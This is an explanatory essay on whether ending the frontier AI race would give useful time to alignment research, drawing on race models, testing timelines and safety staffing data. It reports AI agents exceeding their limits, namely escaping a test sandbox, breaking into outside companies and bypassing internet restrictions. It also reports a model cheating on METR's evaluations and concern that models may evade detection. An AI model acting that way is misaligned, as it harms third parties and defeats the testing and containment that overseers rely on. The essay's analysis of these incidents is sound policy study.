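# Whether ending the frontier AI race would buy useful time for alignment research

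## The claim that ending the race buys time

The frontier AI race is the competition between companies, and between states, to build the most capable AI systems first. As of late 2026, American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead it, and Chinese developers are some months behind. To produce a new system, a company trains a model on a huge body of data, using a very large computer for weeks or months (a training run), and then refines the model. The company that finishes a better model first tends to win customers, investors and staff, and governments see economic and military power at stake.

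Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, tests of how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A July 2026 OpenAI cybersecurity test of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, illustrates the problem. In an effort to score higher, the agents escaped the locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies that nobody had asked them to attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

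A developer that spends three extra months looking for behaviour of this kind falls three months behind unless its rivals wait too, and it cannot make them wait. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats this as a collective action problem in which all developers would be better off if they all cooperated on safety, but each believes it is better off defecting. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first. In November 2026, it wrote that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies have an interest in blaming their haste on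 rivals, so statements like these establish that developers feel the pressure, but not how much less safety work they have done because of it.

Many people conclude that the race has to end. If no rival were close behind, a developer could test a model for longer, hold it back, or wait until researchers understood its previous one.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 signatories for the first day, and Simon Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's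 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they named "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of agents like the one in July, equally misaligned but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. The letter and the essay show that people who build these systems share the worry, but they are not evidence that a slowdown would work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's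 chief executive, has also said that his company helped shape the letter's wording.

By the end of November the dispute had shifted to how much slowing was necessary and who should decide it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Anthropic put off its next large training run by at least six weeks. According to the same story, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president proposed that developers agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Neither plan would halt development,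 and they differ mainly in whether the law or an agreement between companies sets the pace, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes. A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, that many years of slowdown were necessary and that only an international agreement could achieve this.

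### Three ways to end the race

Slowing AI progress is different from ending the race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists a decline in general funding as one way progress could slow, but such a decline would leave every competitor in place. Competitors could also end the race by merging, then develop AI faster together. Proposals that act on the competition itself take three forms.

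A *single international project* is one jointly governed programme that alone may develop frontier AI. *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, contains a draft of one in which the member countries ban frontier training runs outside the project. The monopoly matters for safety because, with nobody close behind, the project could stop for a few months whenever its researchers needed to, though it would not be obliged to. Forethought's version would also fund significantly larger training runs, and a programme with pooled money, chips and talent might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than the companies it replaced.

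In a *coordinated slowdown*, several developers continue working below a shared, verified capability ceiling. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes one. Axios' *First look* quotes its call for "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely", with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, postponed to 2040. The developers would still be competitors, and each would gain if it could exceed the ceiling unnoticed. They would also need a way to measure capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, with lower scores being better. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, the model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99 and the company's recent models score below 0.8. Diario TI reports that Pachocki conceded the figure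 is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also cannot check it, because OpenAI calculates it on its own internal code.

A *halt* is an agreement to stop raising frontier capability for a period. Lifland wants the United States to pause before any agreement exists. It would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that its offer is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that safe development is possible.

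Evidence about one of these arrangements may not apply to another. The history of large scientific collaborations is relevant to a single project, which would have to share out money, sites and votes among governments, but is of little relevance to a halt, under which nobody builds anything. Studies of how companies behave under competitive pressure apply to a coordinated slowdown, because the companies would still be there. The danger from an outsider also differs. Suppose that a rival is nine months behind and advances at the leader's previous pace. If the leader halts, the rival catches up in nine months. If the leader continues at half speed, the gap closes half as fast and the rival catches up in eighteen months. A single project running at full speed would keep its lead over that rival, but it would not slow AI development.

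### Five conditions

For any of the three to buy *useful* time, five things have to be true:

1. Competition costs safety work something.
2. Ending the competition delays dangerous capabilities.
3. Rivals and better algorithms do not use up the delay.
4. The extra time produces alignment progress.
5. The time comes at a capability level where that progress helps.

The claim fails if any link fails completely. More often, a link will hold only partly, and then it matters how much. Grace suspected that people debating AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay. If an agreement postpones a capability by two years among its members, and an outsider reaches it ten months into that delay, the agreement has gained ten months, which is well short of two years but may still be worth having.

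Competition might do no net harm to safety work. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which job candidates chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and told the companies they turned down, which then took more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and in the same essay he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". But Forethought's note, whose author has no such company to defend, also reports more hesitation about an international project, in part because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. This argument is strongest against a single project that keeps up the old pace, because such a project can only give back to safety work what rivalry had taken from it. A halt would add time even if rivalry had taken none.

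The delay is measured in *calendar time*, the months or years that pass before a given AI capability exists. If an agreement moves the arrival of AI that can do all AI research from January 2028 to January 2029, the gain is twelve months. The length of a pause is a poor guide to the delay it causes. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continued. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect, and it is a simulation with wide uncertainty, but the distinction between the length of a pause and the resulting delay does not depend on the exact figure.

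Whether a delay lasts depends partly on how close rivals are. A project's *lead* over a rival is how long ago it had the capability the rival has now. If a Chinese model matches today what an American company had nine months ago, the American lead is nine months. In the story that WPXI carried, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Catch-up time* is how long a rival needs to reach a leader that has stopped, and it can differ from the lead. A rival that steals the leader's model might close a nine-month lead in one month, while a rival short of chips might take two years. Lifland's case for an international agreement rests on these quantities, since a lead of some months is too short for a slowdown of many years.

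Better methods shorten a delay even when no rival is near. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given capability. If new methods halved the requirement every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 25,000 in two years. A fixed limit on the size of training runs therefore loosens over time. The draft treaty in Forethought's note sets its limit at 10²⁷ calculations and lets the project change the number as methods improve. The looser the limit, the more *excluded compute* matters. Excluded compute is AI chips that the project or agreement does not control or does not know about, such as those in an undeclared data centre. The agreement can also create an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips and methods that would allow very fast progress once a restriction ends. If factories kept making AI chips throughout a two-year halt, developers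 could train on two years' output as soon as the halt ended, and some of the time gained would be lost.

If ending the race did buy months, Amodei would spend them on more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. How much the extra months would help depends on how much of that work needs *serial time*, the time that a chain of dependent research steps takes however many people work on it. If researchers must train a model, observe it for three months and use the result to design the next experiment, four rounds take a year for a team of ten or a team of a thousand. If the work splits into independent pieces, more staff could finish it sooner without any delay to AI. Amodei hopes for great benefit from a year or two, but Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or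 two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help in the research. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough to match the full potential acceleration in training methods, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

The last condition concerns when the extra time comes. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023, when others first called for one, would have made little sense, because the models of that day could not deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world, and so offered little to study. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". One of the objections that Grace collected in 2022 takes this reasoning further. It holds that if safety work is most productive just before the dangerous system exists, developers should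 get as close to that system as possible, then stop and do the work. Forethought's author also wants the extra time to come late, but because far more labour will be available for safety once AI systems can do research themselves. On this view, the best moment might be when developers have *top-expert-level AI*, which matches or exceeds the best human experts in every field without being far beyond them.

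That moment could be short. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates rapidly. A developer's systems might go from expert level to something much stronger within months, and Forethought's author values a monopoly largely because it would let the developer pause during those months. The developer would also need to know when to stop. Pachocki expects further capabilities to emerge as models reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7. By his account, the company cannot yet name these capabilities, and its tests might not cover them.

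## What competition has done to the time given to safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race could make developers less careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

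Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But among *n* equal teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if μ/(*en*) exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, this collective action problem leads two teams to each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50%, and five teams to each choose 0.2, which makes it 80%.

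Knowledge about capabilities usually makes things worse. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second-place team divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader takes only 0.3 of full precautions.

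Adding competitors can sometimes reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge, which is roughly what a single international project would do.

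In the model, a team could make its AI completely safe if it accepted the delay. Nobody can do that today for AI far beyond human ability. The model therefore explains why racing developers would use fewer of the safety measures they already know, but it cannot show whether a developer without rivals would discover the measures still missing.

### Close races and luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to a race between two states. A quantity *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a small advantage matters. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is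 10. As *m* approaches zero, cutting safety hardly improves a state's chances, so both states take full precautions. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

When capabilities are public knowledge, rivals race harder if they learn that they are close and ease off if they learn that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their worked example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once decisiveness reaches about *m* = 6.

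They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers know how effort turns into results. Frontier AI mostly fits that description, and the leading American companies are only months apart, which puts them close to the conditions the model treats as dangerous. But a company that finishes second still sells its product, so commercial enmity is probably well below 1, though enmity between states may be higher.

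In these models, a developer's behaviour depends on what it believes about its rivals, and that belief can be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. An agreement that ended the race among its members would therefore leave some of the pressure in place if they still feared a secret project outside it.

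In *Racing to the Precipice* with public information, the trailing team matters only as a threat, but the later model also describes its safety choice. When decisiveness is very high, the trailing state takes 1 − *e* times the leader's precautions, where *e* is enmity, so it takes a tenth as many when enmity is 0.9. A little experimental evidence shows the same tendency in people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experimenters had made unsafe development faster, and the players had no customers to lose and no disaster to live through, so the result supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it would be in a real company.

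*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two newer models that bear on what an agreement could do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms under a shared risk of disaster. They found that the firms can race forever only when the risk is low, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A coordinated slowdown therefore needs the openness that *Racing to the Precipice* warns about, even though secrecy may restrain developers who are going to race anyway.

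### Testing time since GPT-4

The best-known claim that competition has cut the time given to safety work comes from a *Financial Times* story of 11 April 2025. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, summarised it as saying that OpenAI used to allow months for safety testing and now gave days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who described tests that were less thorough as well as shorter. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had gone through six months of testing. Testers had days for the new model, o3, and the sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts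 safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The length of a test can matter a good deal, since testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months in, according to Windows Central.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics had also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model from before training ends. OpenAI answered that these were nearly identical to the final models. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks.

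The contrast between six months and a few days exaggerates the change, because the six months cover the whole testing period for GPT-4 and the days are what individual testers had for later models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, but it never stated how long any of them had access. Later figures are better. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so single figures could be wrong, and many models are missing because nobody published a duration. The main entries since 2024 are these:

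| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's count |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
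| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing windows of about a week were already normal in September 2024, well before the newspaper's story. METR's time with OpenAI's models then rose from six days to three weeks before falling to two. METR had more time with o3 than the "days" that the newspaper's sources described, though other testers may have had less. These numbers do not fit a simple account in which competition intensifies and testing time shrinks every year.

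However, a week of testing may give less assurance than it used to. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can run existing tests but seldom have time to design new ones, build the software that lets a model show what it can do, or repeat a test that failed. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For longer access, the developer must supply staff to supervise it and may have to delay a release. The model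 may also change so much in those weeks that the evaluators test something different from what customers get.

Days of access also don't fully measure effort. OpenAI says it has expanded its work with outside evaluators since GPT-4, and Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine of them for GPT-5. Nine groups with two weeks each might do more work than a few experts with several months. But they would all be working at the same time, and an evaluator who found something strange on the last day would have no time to follow it up.

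Extra weeks would not solve every problem with testing either. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It was more worried that future models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade detection. It said evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule that out, which traditional testing before release does not provide.

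Some evaluators are starting to get such access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) records that one METR evaluator worked on site at Anthropic for three weeks. It also notes that developers often use new models internally before selling them, so even a long inspection goes out of date quickly unless the evaluator stays. If this kind of work spreads, the number of days before a release will be a weaker measure of how much safety work a developer allows.

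Outside testers can also lose access to models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though the institute had tested the previous model. Ticong found no stated reason for the difference. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, so concern about containment is at least as plausible an explanation as a rush to release. Anthropic also continued some outside testing, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 from the same month, done in partnership with Anthropic.

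### Commitments that depend on rivals

Written policies are in one respect better evidence than testing schedules, because developers cite competitors in them as a reason for their decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its public commitment to match safeguards to the danger of its models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing, but version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

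OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has contained a related clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Both provisions make a company's caution depend on what others do, much as the race models would predict. They are evidence that competition has weakened what companies are willing to promise. They also imply that a developer with a secure lead, or with rivals under the same rules, would lose its stated excuse for going ahead. But companies can easily weaken or restore a promise, and neither provision proves that a company has yet skipped a precaution because of a rival.

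### Pauses in the middle of the race

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers did hold back while their rivals were still close. According to Axios, Altman said that the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models being prepared for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever succeeds. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

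OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on the 20th. The company said it would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no fixed length for the pause and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

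OpenAI had earlier restricted access to an internal model that works by itself for long periods. In July, it wrote that it had restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance, so a developer also needs to monitor a model closely and be able to stop it or return to an earlier version.

Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its monitoring after the unauthorised actions in the British tests, Ticong reports. It also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's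 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These cases rule out the strongest version of the claim, that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. A company that gives up weeks of training on its best models, or a planned release, is making a real sacrifice for safety. Zuckerberg's example even supports the view that companies can make such decisions without an agreement.

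But the pauses were mostly responses to something that had already gone wrong, in public or in the company's own tests. The race models concern how much precaution developers take before anything has gone wrong. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company faces angry customers, investigators and its own staff, which makes stopping more attractive. The pauses whose lengths are known were also short. Two weeks is a small part of a lead of several months, and OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in August, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by stopping alone. The overlap was accidental, but a coordinated slowdown would try to arrange something similar.

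### How much of this is due to competition

OpenAI attributes shorter testing to automation, which must be part of the explanation, since a developer can repeat an automated test on a new model in hours. But if automation explained everything, evaluators would have enough time, and Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that some do not. Automation helps less with new kinds of behaviour than with known dangers, because somebody first has to invent a test for the new behaviour.

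Developers also release models far more often than they did in 2023. METR evaluated at least four OpenAI releases between February and November 2025, and the testing periods it disclosed add up to about 57 days, using the lower figure for o3. That is much less than six months but far more than a few days a year. A shorter test can be reasonable when a new model differs little from the last one. Charnock and colleagues accept lighter access for minor updates, though they would still give evaluators 20 business days. Competition probably encourages rapid releases, but so does the money that better models bring in, which a company without rivals would also earn.

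The eight people who spoke to the *Financial Times* are a self-selected group, because staff who are content with a testing schedule have little reason to call a journalist. This hardly affects the evidence on how long testing lasted, since developers' own safety reports contain similar figures. It matters more for the claim that OpenAI hurried because of Meta, Google and xAI. That claim rests on what these people believed about decisions that others may have made, although the wording of the two companies' policies makes their belief more plausible.

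No frontier developer works without competitors, so nobody can observe how long one would test a model if it had none. The closest case is GPT-4, which OpenAI began testing in August 2022, before ChatGPT set off the present commercial race. But GPT-4 is only one model from one company, which had fewer automated tests and less experience then than it has now.

Comparing companies in the same race also does not establish how competition has affected the time given to safety work. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the longest continuous access that OpenAI had given an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, compared with three to five weeks for Google DeepMind and more than five for xAI. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These large differences mean that management and local rules matter as well as rivalry.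 xAI's figure is evidence against the idea that companies trying to catch up test least, but xAI reported the figure itself and did not name its evaluators.

The testing time at stake is easier to bound than the cause of its reduction. A developer that now gives outsiders one week with each model would add three weeks by giving them the EU's 20 business days, or about 25 weeks by returning to the six months of GPT-4, if every evaluator had access for the whole period. Even if competition caused the entire difference, ending the race would restore between a few weeks and half a year of testing per model, and only if the new project or agreement set that time aside for testing.

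## Whether competition has raised or lowered the total amount of alignment research

Testing before release is only one part of safety work. A company that rushes its tests may still fund more alignment research than a slower, poorer organisation would, so short testing periods don't show whether competition has reduced the amount of research.

When people argue about the total amount of alignment research, they often mean different things. Some mean the share of a developer's resources that goes to alignment, and others mean how much alignment research the field does each month. The most important measure for safety is the total alignment research completed before AI reaches a particular dangerous capability. A company whose budget triples can halve the share it gives to alignment and still do 50% more alignment research each month. But if it also reaches the dangerous capability in half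 the time, it will have done less in total.

### A worked example

Suppose that competing developers together have 10 units of resources a month, where a unit is a fixed bundle of staff and chips. They give 5% to alignment and reach a dangerous capability after 12 months. Now suppose that a single international project replaces them. It has 4 units a month, because private investors have left, and takes 24 months to reach the same capability.

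| | Units a month | Months | Alignment share | Alignment work a month | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | 10 | 12 | 5% | 0.5 | 6 |
| Single project | 4 | 24 | 5% | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Single project | 4 | 24 | 15% | 0.6 | 14.4 |

With the same 5% share, the project does less alignment work than the competing developers despite having twice as long. To match them, it needs a share of 6.25%, since 4 × 24 × 6.25% = 6. More generally, a project with *b* times the developers' monthly resources that takes *k* times as long needs 1/(*bk*) times their share, which in this example is 1/(0.4 × 2) = 1.25 times. If the project delayed the capability by only three months, *k* would be 1.25 and it would need twice their share, or 10%.

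The result depends heavily on the example's assumed arrival dates. The competing developers spend 114 units on work other than alignment before they reach the dangerous capability, whereas the project, at a 5% alignment share, spends only 91.2. This could be realistic, because rival companies repeat each other's work and a slower project can use ideas that outsiders publish in the meantime. But if the project also had to spend 114 units, it would need 30 months at a 5% share and would do 6 units of alignment work, the same as the competing developers. Total alignment work would then be 114 × *s*/(1 − *s*) regardless of the monthly budget, so the project could increase it only by raising the alignment share *s*, not by developing more slowly.

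Resources also grow, which the example omits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose compute, its stock of working chips, doubles every six months. At the start of an 18-month period in which AI becomes dangerous, 50% of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If these shares stay constant, 57% of the period's safety compute is used in the last six months. Six more months at the end would more than double the total if the stock of chips kept doubling.

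Gan also assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. A developer that moved ten percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety would triple its safety share, from 5% to 15%, and slow capability research by only about 11%. If it took the compute from serving customers instead, capability research would not slow at all. In Gan's main scenario, extra safety compute taken from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the result is only an illustration. But if the square-root assumption is roughly right, a regulator could substantially raise the cumulative total of safety research by requiring developers to give it a minimum share of compute, without ending the race.

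Alignment research also varies in usefulness. Rival teams may duplicate each other's experiments or catch each other's mistakes. Researchers may learn more from studying a recent model than an old one.

### Counts of researchers, papers and spending

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed headcount for that year, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. Its author listed 70 technical organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess for each. The same author estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers in 2022, but the newer list includes more organisations, so the field may have grown by less than that doubling suggests.

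Only about 15% of the technical researchers on the list work for the companies in the race: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The UK AI Security Institute alone has 50. Readers thought some of these figures were too low. One put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that the author's numbers for past years kept going up, and suggested that the current total might be 50–100% too small.

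Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, gives a much higher count for the companies. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people working full time on safety, about 3% of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted generously, including security work, the protection of users' mental health, temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty programmes. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but none offered a better one. For Anthropic, Glass.ai found 119 people where the other list has 40, so the definition of safety work affects the count more than any trend over a year or two.

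Publication counts are harder to interpret. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety accounted for 2% of AI research, and that the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. That count included work on bias and other subjects well outside alignment. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* covered the companies up to 2025, using a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. But the Anthropic sample left out posts that appear only on the company's separate alignment site. A company's safety share can also fall while its safety research grows, if it has begun to publish more about its products.

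The best figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate covers one week at one company and uses the company's own definition of safety work. It is below Gan's starting assumption of 9%, in which safety gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if developers coordinate on the pace of progress, but the direction would depend on what they agree. Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million for 2024.

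These numbers are fairly clear evidence that monthly alignment research has increased as the race has intensified, but weak evidence that the race caused the increase. In the 2025 headcount, growth sped up around 2020, two years before ChatGPT set off the current commercial competition, and most of the researchers counted work outside the competing companies.

### What competition has paid for

Alignment researchers need models to study, and competing companies have built them. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that staying at the frontier lets the company do empirical safety research and gives it a platform to call for regulation. Researchers have good reason to want recent models, since a finding about a weak model may not hold for a strong one. Stronger models might also do some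 of the research.

Kaplan was explaining why Anthropic should not stop while others went ahead. His argument supports taking part in an existing race, but it does not show that the race makes researchers better off. If every developer halted, Anthropic's researchers could still study the most advanced models in the world, and would lack only the models that nobody had built yet.

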